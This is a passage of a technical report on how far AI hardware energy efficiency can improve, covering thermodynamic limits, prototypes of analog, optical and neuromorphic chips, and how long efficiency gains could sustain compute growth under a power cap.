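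The beam lost less energy because air resists it far less than water resists a bead. But weak friction also makes the beam lose heat slowly. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) traces the extra energy needed for fast erasure to friction in heavily damped memories and to warming of the memory in lightly damped ones. Repeating fast erasures makes the warming worse, and *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) examines how this threatens reliability. Theorists are still working out how to erase such a memory in a given time with the least work. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) proposes a minimum for fast erasures at any level of friction.

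Reliability takes energy because heat can push a bit over the energy barrier between its two states. The chance falls exponentially with the barrier's height, to around 1% at 0.1 electronvolts (4 kT) and far below one in a trillion at 1 electronvolt (39 kT, or 56 times the Landauer bound). Ordinary circuits lose the energy of the barrier, but thermodynamics doesn't require this, since a slow enough procedure can recover it.

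*Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (Chen and Limmer, 2026) models this loss in two common kinds of memory. In one of them, dynamic memory (DRAM), a capacitor holds charge for a 1 and none for a 0. Connecting the capacitor straight to ground wastes ½CV² if it held a 1 and nothing if it held a 0, an average of ¼CV². The modelled capacitor has about the capacitance of a modern transistor's gate. At a driving voltage of only 0.08 volts, its average loss is about 32 times the Landauer bound, and at 0.7 volts it would be about 2,600 times the bound.

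Changing the voltages gradually reduces the energy lost when erasing a bit in DRAM. Static memory (SRAM) draws power continuously to hold its bit, so erasing it too slowly also wastes energy. The most efficient erasure in SRAM therefore takes a finite time.

In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) counted individual electrons on the capacitor of a silicon DRAM cell at 300 kelvin and found that the heat always exceeded the limit, even with unlimited time. A capacitor has only one equilibrium charge at any given voltage, so unlike a double well, it cannot be in equilibrium while it holds an unknown bit. When the transistor connects it to the voltage line, charge rushes in or out and wastes energy.

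The waste grows as errors become rarer. The formula that Shimizu and colleagues fitted to their cell gives about 4.3 kT, or six times the bound, when one erasure in 700 fails. Extended to one failure in 10¹⁵, it gives about 32 kT, or 46 times the bound. They expect the same constraint in much of modern electronics, since most circuits combine transistors and capacitors as their cell does.

### From bits to FLOP

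Converting a limit on bit erasures per joule into a limit on FLOP per joule requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, assumes ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases eight bits, and the other two allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, this gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 10¹³ by the note's estimate, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a factor of three million.

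Ten erasures would be enough only for a circuit that erased just the information the operation itself discards. A conventional multiplier contains many gates, and each one that switches overwrites its previous output. Even the best 8-bit circuit uses as much energy per operation as switching a transistor roughly 1,000 to 1,650 times, excluding control logic.

The table counts each switch as one erased bit and compares the result with Rubin's 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 8 bits. The last column assumes that each erasure uses 50 times the bound, roughly the energy needed to represent a bit reliably, which the circuit then dissipates.

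| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Headroom above Rubin at the Landauer bound | Headroom at 50 times the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 million times | 92,000 times |
| 1,000 | 46,000 times | 920 times |
| 3,000 | 15,000 times | 310 times |

The lowest figure is only twice Ho and colleagues' central estimate for conventional chips, which is 154-fold headroom at 8 bits. Forethought also cites their roughly 200-fold estimate as the room left "within the current paradigm". The two estimates are therefore compatible. To get from hundreds to millions, engineers would have to build circuits that erase about a hundredth as many bits and lose almost none of the energy that keeps each bit reliable.

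### The minimum energy per token

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) apply the bound to a whole token of text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), but the average is nearer 4 bits because English is predictable. They use 12 bits as a working figure, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. They estimate that a token actually takes about 1.8 joules, or 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

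Landauer's bound applies to the information a computer erases, not the information it produces. The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules is therefore roughly the least heat released by clearing one old token from memory to make room for another. It does not cover the computation that determines the new token.

Litowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a token takes about 10¹² FLOP and that each FLOP involves many erasures. Even ten erasures per FLOP would mean 10¹³ erasures per token, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which shrinks the gap from 5 × 10¹⁹ to about 60 million. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the gap is about 600,000. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* presents the original gap as "runway for hardware improvement", but nearly twelve of its almost twenty orders of magnitude come from leaving out the computation.

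Physics also permits fewer than ten erasures per FLOP. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) calculates the thermodynamic minimum for a model that multiplies its input by a single fixed weight. Dividing the output by the weight recovers the input, so almost no information is lost and the minimum is close to zero. Rounding can destroy some information, and in larger models many inputs can lead to the same output, but a computer that keeps its input, such as the user's prompt, has not yet erased it. The true minimum for a token therefore depends on what the machine keeps. To approach the 12-bit figure, a machine would have to carry out a trillion operations with almost no erasure.

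### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer uses steps that it can undo, so it never has to discard information along the way. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that such a machine is possible in principle. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli later designed logic gates for such computers.

A Toffoli gate takes three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if both are 1. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. The inputs are still there, so no information is lost, and applying the gate a second time returns c to 0. If c starts at 1, the gate gives NAND, which is enough to build any logic circuit. A Fredkin gate swaps two bits if a third is 1, and it is also reversible because applying it again undoes the swap.

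These gates leave behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates avoided. Bennett's solution has three stages:

1. Run the computation forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns all the other memory to its blank starting state.

This takes about twice as many operations and enough memory for every intermediate result. A computer can save memory by repeating more of the work. Suppose it divides a computation into stretches and stores a checkpoint after each one. It can run the first two stretches, then reverse the first to clear its checkpoint, so it advances two stretches in three runs. If it applies the same method to pairs of stretches, then to pairs of pairs, and so on, it can complete 1,024 stretches with no more than 11 checkpoints stored at a time, but this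 takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs, about 58 times the original work.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also changes voltages gradually. Charging a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V wastes ½CV². Raising the voltage steadily over a time t, through a resistance R, wastes about CV² × RC/t, so taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth.

With a fixed power supply, running gates more slowly can increase total computation. If each gate runs ten times more slowly and uses a tenth of the energy per operation, it draws a hundredth of the power. The same supply can then run 100 times as many gates, which perform ten times as many operations per second. But each unit of computing capacity needs ten times as much hardware. The extra operations that reversibility requires reduce the gain, and leakage limits how far slowing down can help.

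Experiments support the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing information and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. Practical reversible chips are at the prototype stage. Even an ideal one would eventually have to clear its old inputs and answers, but for a language model these contain far fewer bits than the intermediate results.

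### The dispute over the brain

The human brain is sometimes offered as evidence of what efficient hardware could achieve. In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size, which would leave little room for a better machine. The argument depends mainly on wires:

- A reliable bit needs up to about 1 electronvolt, over 50 times the Landauer bound.
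- A wire acts like a chain of devices about a nanometre long, and each one loses that much energy whenever a bit passes. This comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to the figure for real chips.
- If the brain's wiring carries about 10 bits a second, it needs about 1 watt.
- Synapses, the connections between neurons, do noisy analogue multiplication. Matching 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers per operation and adds between 0.1 and 1 watt.

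The total is one or two watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual use at about 10.

The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each step. It argues that a computer can in principle recover the energy that keeps a bit reliable. It also argues that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any, and that multiplication does not have to be analogue. Counting only the 16 input bits, it puts the minimum energy for an 8-bit digital multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with an estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts that it attributes to Cannell.

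Cannell answered that the claim was about conventional, irreversible computers, which do lose that energy, and agreed to state the restriction more carefully. Cannell also thinks that optical links are too bulky to replace the short wires on a chip and that superconducting wires are impractical for the foreseeable future. The reply's author objected that these are engineering difficulties, which future inventors might overcome.

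The reply is right about thermodynamics. Two physicists consulted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also doubted that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) adds that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

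Cannell's narrower claim is more plausible, but the wire rule supports it only weakly. The formula CV² gives a loss of about 200 femtojoules per millimetre for an ordinary chip wire at 1 volt, fairly close to Cannell's figure. At 0.1 volts the formula gives only 2, while Cannell's rule gives about 10, so the match at ordinary voltages doesn't establish a physical minimum, even for conventional wires.

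Cannell used the same reasoning to estimate that GPUs from 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits. That is more pessimistic than the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Both estimates concern conventional circuits, so they don't show that other kinds of hardware would face the same limit.

### Removing the heat

A computer working at the Landauer bound would still have to get rid of its heat. In 2003, Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues calculated the heat from a surface packed with the smallest possible switches, each using the minimum energy. According to a reader's comment on the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), the result was 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, about a thousand times the roughly 6,000 watts per square centimetre at the surface of the sun. An H100 produces less than 90 watts per square centimetre of processor. To stay below 100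 watts per square centimetre, a designer would have to reduce the density or speed of the ideal switches by a factor of at least 50,000.

Heat removal therefore limits how much computation fits into a given space, not how much can be done per joule. A 100-megawatt data centre produces 100 megawatts of heat however efficient its chips are, and its operator can spread the chips over a larger area. But spreading out the switches within a chip lengthens its wires, which increases the energy per operation. Cannell describes the same tradeoff in the brain, where reducing the width tenfold would shorten the wiring but concentrate the same heat on a hundredth of the surface.

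Reversible circuits could ease this tradeoff. If running ten times more slowly cuts the heat from each gate a hundredfold, a designer could stack 100 layers of gates in the area of one without increasing the total heat, and keep the wires between them short.

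## What prototypes of other hardware have shown

Small analog arrays have reached about 50 femtojoules (fJ) per operation, compared with 131 fJ for 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin. Larger and more complete prototypes have used about 100 to 1,200 fJ, and most have run only small models. Some papers give far lower figures, but these often leave out the energy used by lasers, converters or memory.

Researchers usually report efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. Dividing 1,000 by that number gives the energy per operation in femtojoules.

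### Analog computing inside memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Each input is applied as a voltage along a row, and each cell in that row passes a current equal to voltage × conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore multiplies and adds without moving its weights, but it needs an analog-to-digital converter to read each sum.

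*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and Micron that bonds a logic chip to flash memory. It takes 8-bit inputs, and its errors are slightly smaller than those of digital arithmetic with 3-bit weights. An image classifier with 11 million weights scored 95.96% on a ten-category test when run on the prototype, against 96.39% in software. On a hundred-category test the gap was wider, 76.57% against 79.8%. The chip did only the matrix multiplications, and software did the rest.

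The table converts the figures that Narayanan and colleagues compiled for their own chip and five others.

| Chip | Memory | Weights held | Energy per operation (fJ) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | NAND flash | 24 million | 238 | Classifying images |
| Video chip, 2022 | NOR flash | 76 million | 192 | Detecting body poses |
| IBM Hermes, 2023 | Phase-change | 4 million | 102 | Classifying images |
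| IBM speech chip, 2023 | Phase-change | 8.5 million | 50 | Transcribing speech |
| Resistive-memory chip, 2025 | Resistive | 64,000 | 48 | Reading handwritten digits |
| Digital in-memory chip, 2026 | SRAM | 128,000 | 16 | Not specified |

These figures cover only the arrays and their converters, while Rubin's 131 fJ also covers main memory, control logic and links to other chips. For example, Ambrogio and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, spread a model of 45 million weights over five speech chips that lacked the digital cores and working memory a product would need. The figures also depend on precision. Hermes uses about 400 fJ per operation in its more precise mode, according to Katti and colleagues.

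The lowest figure in the table, 16 fJ per operation, is for a digital chip that does its arithmetic beside the memory cells. The figure excludes the energy used to reload weights, which the chip must do often because it stores few of them. It is about a third of the 50 fJ per operation implied by the minimum that Mamaluy and colleagues give for 8-bit digital logic. Either that minimum is too high or the test conditions were unusually favourable.

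The flash prototype's main advance is capacity. At its density, a model with 70 billion weights would take up about as much area as 17 H100 processors, compared with about 3,000 at the density of Hermes.

Evidence on language models is limited. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues, in *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, ran a small language model with 7.1 million distinct weights, and its average accuracy was 1.8% below the digital version's. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, on resistive memory a day after the weights were programmed. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. They raised it to 72.2% by subtracting the average input and applying Hadamard transforms, which NVIDIA also uses in 4-bit training.

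Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog chips could be 40 to 140 times as efficient as an A100 for models that fit on them. The A100 dates from 2020, so the advantage over a current accelerator would be smaller.

### How converters use up the advantage

Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, found that converters use up to 60% of the energy in leading analog in-memory chips. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, explain that a converter's energy grows two- to fourfold with each extra bit of precision, which soon outpaces the energy of digital multipliers, which grows with the square of the number of bits. Analog computing therefore makes sense mainly at 8 bits or fewer.

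Figures from two papers allow a rough estimate of the energy that conversion adds. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, estimates that an analog array would use 0.3 millijoules per token for a model with 7 billion weights, excluding conversion. At 14 billion operations per token, that is 21 fJ per operation. *SimSkip* (2026) uses a modelled figure of 1.929 picojoules for one 8-bit conversion. For a column of 256 cells, which performs 512 operations per conversion, this adds 3.8 fJ per operation.

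A single result can need more than one conversion. The IBM and Micron chip reads each result as the difference between two columns, which takes two conversions. A chip that also feeds in its 8-bit inputs one bit at a time, and converts after each bit, needs 16 conversions per result.

| Conversions per result | Converter energy (fJ per operation) | Total (fJ per operation) | Advantage over Rubin at 8 bits |
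|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 | 6.1 times |
| 1 | 3.8 | 25 | 5.2 times |
| 2 | 7.5 | 29 | 4.5 times |
| 16 | 60 | 82 | 1.6 times |

Converters use 74% of the energy in the last row, a somewhat larger share than in the chips that Kavishwar and Shanbhag surveyed, so this design is a pessimistic case. But the totals leave out the input circuits and all the digital logic around the array.

Taller columns would spread each conversion over more operations, but the sum of more products covers a wider range, so the converter needs more bits to distinguish small differences. Low-bit floating-point formats also widen the range, because an analog column must put numbers on a common scale before adding them. Rojkov and colleagues propose a circuit that adjusts the scale inside each cell. In their model, it handles four more bits of range for the same energy, but they have not reported a working chip.

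### Computing with light

In a simple optical multiplier, light passes through two modulators in turn. If the first lets through 50% of the light and the second 40%, 20% comes out, which is the product of the two. A detector that receives several such beams adds them up. The multiplication itself loses little energy, but the system also needs a laser, electronics to drive the modulators, and converters.

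Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes one of the most complete optical processors so far. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit block format and draws 1.6 watts of optical power and 78 watts of electrical power. Each operation takes 24 fJ of optical energy and about 1,200 fJ in total, which is roughly twice the energy of a 16-bit operation on Rubin. The processor has 50 billion transistors alongside its million optical components, so most of it is conventional electronics. It ran several image models and the early language model BERT without retraining them.

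The laser can also be a large part of the total energy use. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) reports that PACE, an optical chip from the company Lightelligence, achieves 4.21 TOPS/W (238 fJ per operation) without its laser and 2.38 TOPS/W (420 fJ) with it. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. They say PACE solved certain optimisation problems about a hundred times as fast as a GPU, but that measures speed, not energy, and the task was not a neural network.

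In *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) report that their photonic chip achieved 330 TOPS/W, or 3 fJ per operation, at 6 to 7 bits of accuracy. They tested it with Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. If a complete system achieved this efficiency, it would be about 43 times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits.

That seems unlikely to be a measurement of a complete system. The throughput of 1,000 trillion operations per second equals 25,600 optical multipliers × 2 operations × 20 billion cycles per second. A conference abstract on the same design, *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (2026), calls it "total potential throughput" and says the language model was used to test accuracy. The result is good evidence that the components work, but weaker evidence about the energy needed to generate text.

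Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, modelled three other optical designs, including their lasers, modulators and converters. They made some optimistic assumptions, such as ideal passive components, and aimed for 8-bit inputs and the accuracy of roughly 4-bit weights. The best design reached at most 15 TOPS/W (67 fJ per operation), about the same as Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic, and the other two at most 10 and 0.4 TOPS/W. Zhou and colleagues' chip uses a different method, so these limits do not rule out their figure.

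Noise limits the precision of optical chips. In *LightMat-HP*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiplied pairs of numbers on a laboratory prototype and found an average error of about 8% with 3-bit numbers and 16% with 7-bit numbers. They reduced the error by splitting longer numbers into short pieces and adding the results digitally, but this takes more optical operations and more conversions.

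A chip can reach very high efficiency by avoiding converters altogether. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (2023) reports 74,800 TOPS/W, or 0.013 fJ per operation. Light passing through a patterned optical layer did more than 99% of those operations, and the chip sorted images into three categories with 82% accuracy. A language model needs many layers of computation and a large memory, so it would be harder to run one without the parts this chip leaves out.

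### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons by exchanging brief electrical pulses, or spikes. They keep memory close to each artificial neuron and save energy when few neurons are active. Intel's Loihi 2 is the most efficient in the comparison by Katti and colleagues, using about 67 fJ per operation. SpiNNaker2, which is on sale, uses about 156 fJ. BrainScaleS-2, which has analog neurons, uses about 108,000 fJ, so copying the brain more closely does not by itself make a chip efficient.

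A Loihi 2 chip draws 2.26 watts. About 520 of them, drawing 1,170 watts, would match Rubin's 8-bit rate at half its power, but they would lack Rubin's main memory and might compute at lower precision. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that digital neuromorphic chips use the same transistors as other CMOS chips, so any advantage must come from moving less data or skipping inactive neurons. Large language models mostly multiply dense matrices, which offers fewer chances to do either. Researchers have used neuromorphic chips for small, low-power tasks, such as flying an insect-sized drone.

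### Superconducting, thermodynamic and reversible chips

The evidence for these three approaches comes mostly from single devices and small circuits, which makes a fair comparison with an AI accelerator difficult.

**Superconducting logic** represents bits with tiny pulses of current in circuits that have no electrical resistance. Most designs run at about 4 kelvin. Cooling them takes at least 74 joules for every joule the chip uses, and real refrigerators need several times more, so the total energy is at least 75 times the figure for the chip alone.

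**Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips** use random electrical noise as part of the calculation. Designers connect fluctuating circuits so that the circuits' most likely states represent good answers, then read out samples. In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for a company developing such chips, suggest using them for optimisation, linear algebra and models that generate images. They acknowledge that scaling the chips up will take much more work.

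**Reversible CMOS** changes voltages gradually to recover part of the energy in its circuits. Vaire Computing, a start-up, has made a test chip that does this for simple circuits. An energy estimate for a full accelerator would also have to include the losses in the power supply that recycles the energy.

### The case for much lower energy

Mamaluy and colleagues propose a target of 1 to 100 fJ per operation for hardware beyond digital CMOS. A digital multiplication takes thousands of transistor switches, but a suitable analog cell with two transistors and a capacitor could do it by moving charge a few times. They cite a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient within a decade.

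They aim to use 100 to 10,000 times less energy per operation than present systems, which they put at 10,000 to 100,000 fJ. That baseline is far above what current accelerators use at peak performance. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic, at 66 fJ per operation, is already inside the target range, and going from there to 1 fJ would be a 66-fold gain.

Aifer and colleagues argue more broadly that conventional chips spend energy forcing noisy devices to behave like perfect switches, and that algorithms that tolerated the noise could avoid some of that energy use. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building one model's weights permanently into analog hardware. This could save the energy and space that programmable weights need, but the owner would have to replace the hardware to get a better model.

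### The case against

GPUs keep improving, which narrows the lead of earlier prototypes. IBM's Hermes chip, published in 2023, achieved 9.76 TOPS/W, about 3.5 times the H100's dense 8-bit figure but only 1.3 times Rubin's. Rubin's 4-bit figure is higher than its 8-bit one.

A chip that improves only one part of a workload also has a limited effect. Aifer and colleagues apply Amdahl's law: if a chip takes over a fraction x of the work, the largest possible gain is 1 ÷ (1 − x). In the earlier example of an H100 serving 400 users, arithmetic took 69% of the energy, so an optical chip that used no energy for arithmetic would make the system 3.2 times as efficient. Analog memory could also eliminate weight reads, but not reads of each user's attention cache. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B, reading the cache took more energy than multiplying by the weights, so even if the multiplication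 used no energy, the system would be only 1.6 times as efficient when enough users share the weight reads.

Prototypes have also been slow to become products. IBM unveiled its neuromorphic chip TrueNorth in 2014 and has since retired it. Liu and colleagues say that today's AI software assumes digital hardware, and that optical chips still need better manufacturing yields, packaging and control of errors. Developers of a new accelerator would have to solve these problems while competing with chips that NVIDIA already makes in large numbers.

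### What could ship within ten years

Digital neuromorphic chips are the closest to volume production because manufacturers can make them with ordinary processes. Katti and colleagues expect them to be used first in robots and sensors, and think data centres are unlikely to use them alongside GPUs in the near term.

Analog memory has a better chance of affecting data centres. Narayanan and colleagues built their prototype from flash, which factories already produce in huge quantities, and they describe whole-wafer bonding as highly mature. An analog flash chip for running trained models seems plausible within ten years, though at present efficiency operators would have little reason to buy one. Optical processors could also ship in small numbers, but Lightmatter itself now prioritises optical links between ordinary chips. The evidence for superconducting, thermodynamic and reversible accelerators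 is too thin to expect large volumes in that period.

Analog hardware is harder to use for training models than for running trained ones. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that weight updates are more sensitive to numerical errors and to drift in the stored values. It suggests using analog arrays for the large matrix multiplications and digital circuits for the updates, but this design would still have to rewrite the analog weights frequently.

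## How many years of growth efficiency alone could supply

If efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do 100 times as much computation in about 16 years, provided chips have that much room left to improve. The computation used in frontier training runs has recently grown that much in less than three years. Growth in the first few years of a power cap would be slower than the chip trend suggests, because operators take time to replace old chips.

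### Rate and duration

How fast computation grows under a power cap depends only on the annual gain in efficiency. How long it can keep growing also depends on headroom, the factor by which efficiency can still rise. If efficiency is multiplied by g every year, it has risen by a factor of gᵗ after t years. Setting that equal to the headroom H and taking logarithms gives

years to the limit = ln H ÷ ln g

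If the headroom is 100 and efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, the formula gives 4.61 ÷ 0.293, or 15.7 years. The table shows the results for the three long-run growth rates that researchers have estimated from chip specifications.

| Headroom | Years at 1.26× a year | Years at 1.34× a year | Years at 1.40× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 19.9 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
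| 1,000 times | 29.9 | 23.6 | 20.5 |

Large errors in the headroom estimate change the number of years relatively little, because at 34% growth a year, doubling the headroom adds only 2.4 years. Counting from Rubin, the 3- to 15-fold gain implied by industry forecasts would last about 4 to 9 years, and the 150- to 300-fold gain in the central estimate by Ho and colleagues would last 17 to 20. If each operation erased only ten bits, the Landauer bound would allow a 4.6-million-fold gain, which would last 52 years.

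The formula assumes that progress stays steady until it reaches the limit and then stops, but progress would more likely slow down first. A gain of 34% a year is 0.42 doublings a year. If each year brought 10% fewer doublings than the year before, the total would level off at 4.2 doublings, a factor of about 19. Steady growth would reach the same factor in ten years. The years in the table are therefore closer to a minimum time for reaching each limit than to a period of guaranteed growth.

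### How fast computation grows now

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At 34% a year, efficiency gains take 5.5 years to supply one year of 5-fold growth and 3.1 years to supply one year of 2.5-fold growth. A 100-fold gain in efficiency would take 16 years and supply 2.9 years of 5-fold growth or 5.0 years of 2.5-fold growth.

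The 5-fold figure relies partly on outside estimates, because AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that public estimates of the computation used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for some of these models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov suggested that Anthropic may have trained them in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which gets fewer operations out of the same chips. Nesov also pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

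Errors of this size would not change the comparison much. If the estimates for the newest models were three times too high, growth over six years would be about 4.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold. It would then take 4.9 years of efficiency gains to supply one year of that growth.

Most of the growth has come from more power. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data-centre capacity rises from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power rises from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Computation therefore grew 17-fold and power 9.5-fold, so computation per watt grew 1.8-fold, or 34% a year. Epoch AI calculated the computing power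 from the gigawatts, chip specifications and an assumed mix of chips, so this is not an independent measurement of efficiency. At that rate, the same 17-fold increase would have taken almost ten years if capacity had stayed at 0.2 gigawatts.

Growth would probably slow even without a power cap. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once their share can no longer rise, growing 4-fold a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending has recently grown about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 49% more performance every year, which together give roughly the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. Growth under a power cap should therefore be compared with a rate closer to 2.5-fold a year than to 5-fold.

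A freeze on power would also be stricter than a freeze on spending. If spending on chips stopped growing, the amount of computing power bought would still rise by 49% a year if the recent trend continued, as long as operators could get the electricity to run it.

### Why a fleet lags behind its newest chips

The output of a fleet depends on the average efficiency of all its chips, most of which are not new. Suppose an operator replaces the oldest fifth of a fleet each year, measured by the power the chips use, so that the fleet consists of five equal groups, from new to four years old. If new chips improve by 34% a year, the groups are 100%, 75%, 56%, 42% and 31% as efficient as the newest chip, and the average is 61%. The fleet's average efficiency is about 1.7 years behind the newest chip, but it still grows by 34% a year because each group is 34% more efficient than the one before it.

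A fleet whose power had been doubling every year would be younger when a cap took effect. With the same five-year lifetime, the newest chips would use 52% of its power, last year's 26%, and older ones the rest. Its average efficiency would be 82% of the newest chip's. As the fleet aged after the cap, that average would fall towards 61%, slowing the fleet's growth in computation for several years.

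| Years after the cap | Newest chip's efficiency | Fleet's average efficiency | Fleet's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.51 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.22 | 1.95 | 29% |
| 5 | 4.32 | 2.62 | 34% |

Growth starts slowly because a young fleet has few old chips to scrap. In the first year, more than half of the chips the operator removes are only two years old. Over five years the fleet's output grows 3.2-fold while the newest chip improves 4.3-fold, so the ageing sets the operator back by about one year of progress. The AI industry has been expanding at about this rate, so a cap imposed now would probably have a similar effect.

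### What faster replacement costs

An operator could avoid some of this loss by replacing chips more often, but would spend more on chips. Epoch AI's data imply that a GB300 cost about $42,000 in late 2025, or $30 per watt of rated power. It offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000. Its performance is about 3.8 times the H100's on Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits.

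A 1-gigawatt site that delivers 400 megawatts to its accelerators could run about 286,000 GB300s, which would cost $12 billion. The table assumes that later chips cost the same per watt and improve by 34% a year.

| Time to replace the whole fleet | Average efficiency relative to the newest chip | Computation relative to a five-year cycle | GPUs bought per year | Annual cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
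| 5 years | 61% | 1.00 | 57,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 68% | 1.12 | 71,000 | 3.0 |
| 3 years | 77% | 1.27 | 95,000 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 87% | 1.44 | 143,000 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1.65 | 286,000 | 12.0 |

Replacing accelerators every three years instead of every five raises spending on them by 67% and the fleet's computation by 27%, which is less than one year of chip progress. Replacing them every year instead of every two doubles the spending and raises computation by 15%. Each gain comes only once, because the fleet's computation then grows 34% a year whatever the replacement cycle. The spending figures exclude servers and networking, which the operator might also have to replace.

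Factories already make enough chips to replace a fifth of the world's AI accelerators each year. If accelerators receive 40% of the roughly 30 gigawatts that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, this would cost about $72 billion a year. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate they could replace the whole fleet in less than two years. Today most new chips add to the fleet. Under a worldwide cap they could all replace older chips, but chip companies might invest less in the next generation because their market would have stopped expanding.

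### Whether operators would choose to replace chips

Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and running a GPU at $1.84 an hour for the GB200 and $3.57 for Rubin. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI gives for data centres, the 1.87 kilowatts each GB200 needs would cost about 16 cents an hour, or 9% of the total. The share for Rubin is about 8%. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of computing by less than a tenth, which is too little to make most operators scrap a working chip.

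Power makes up a larger share of the cost if the AI company also has to pay for the power plants. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because computation per dollar was doubling every two years and computation per watt only every three. At those rates, after six years a dollar would buy 8 times as much computing power, and each unit of computing power would need a quarter of the electricity, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much power.

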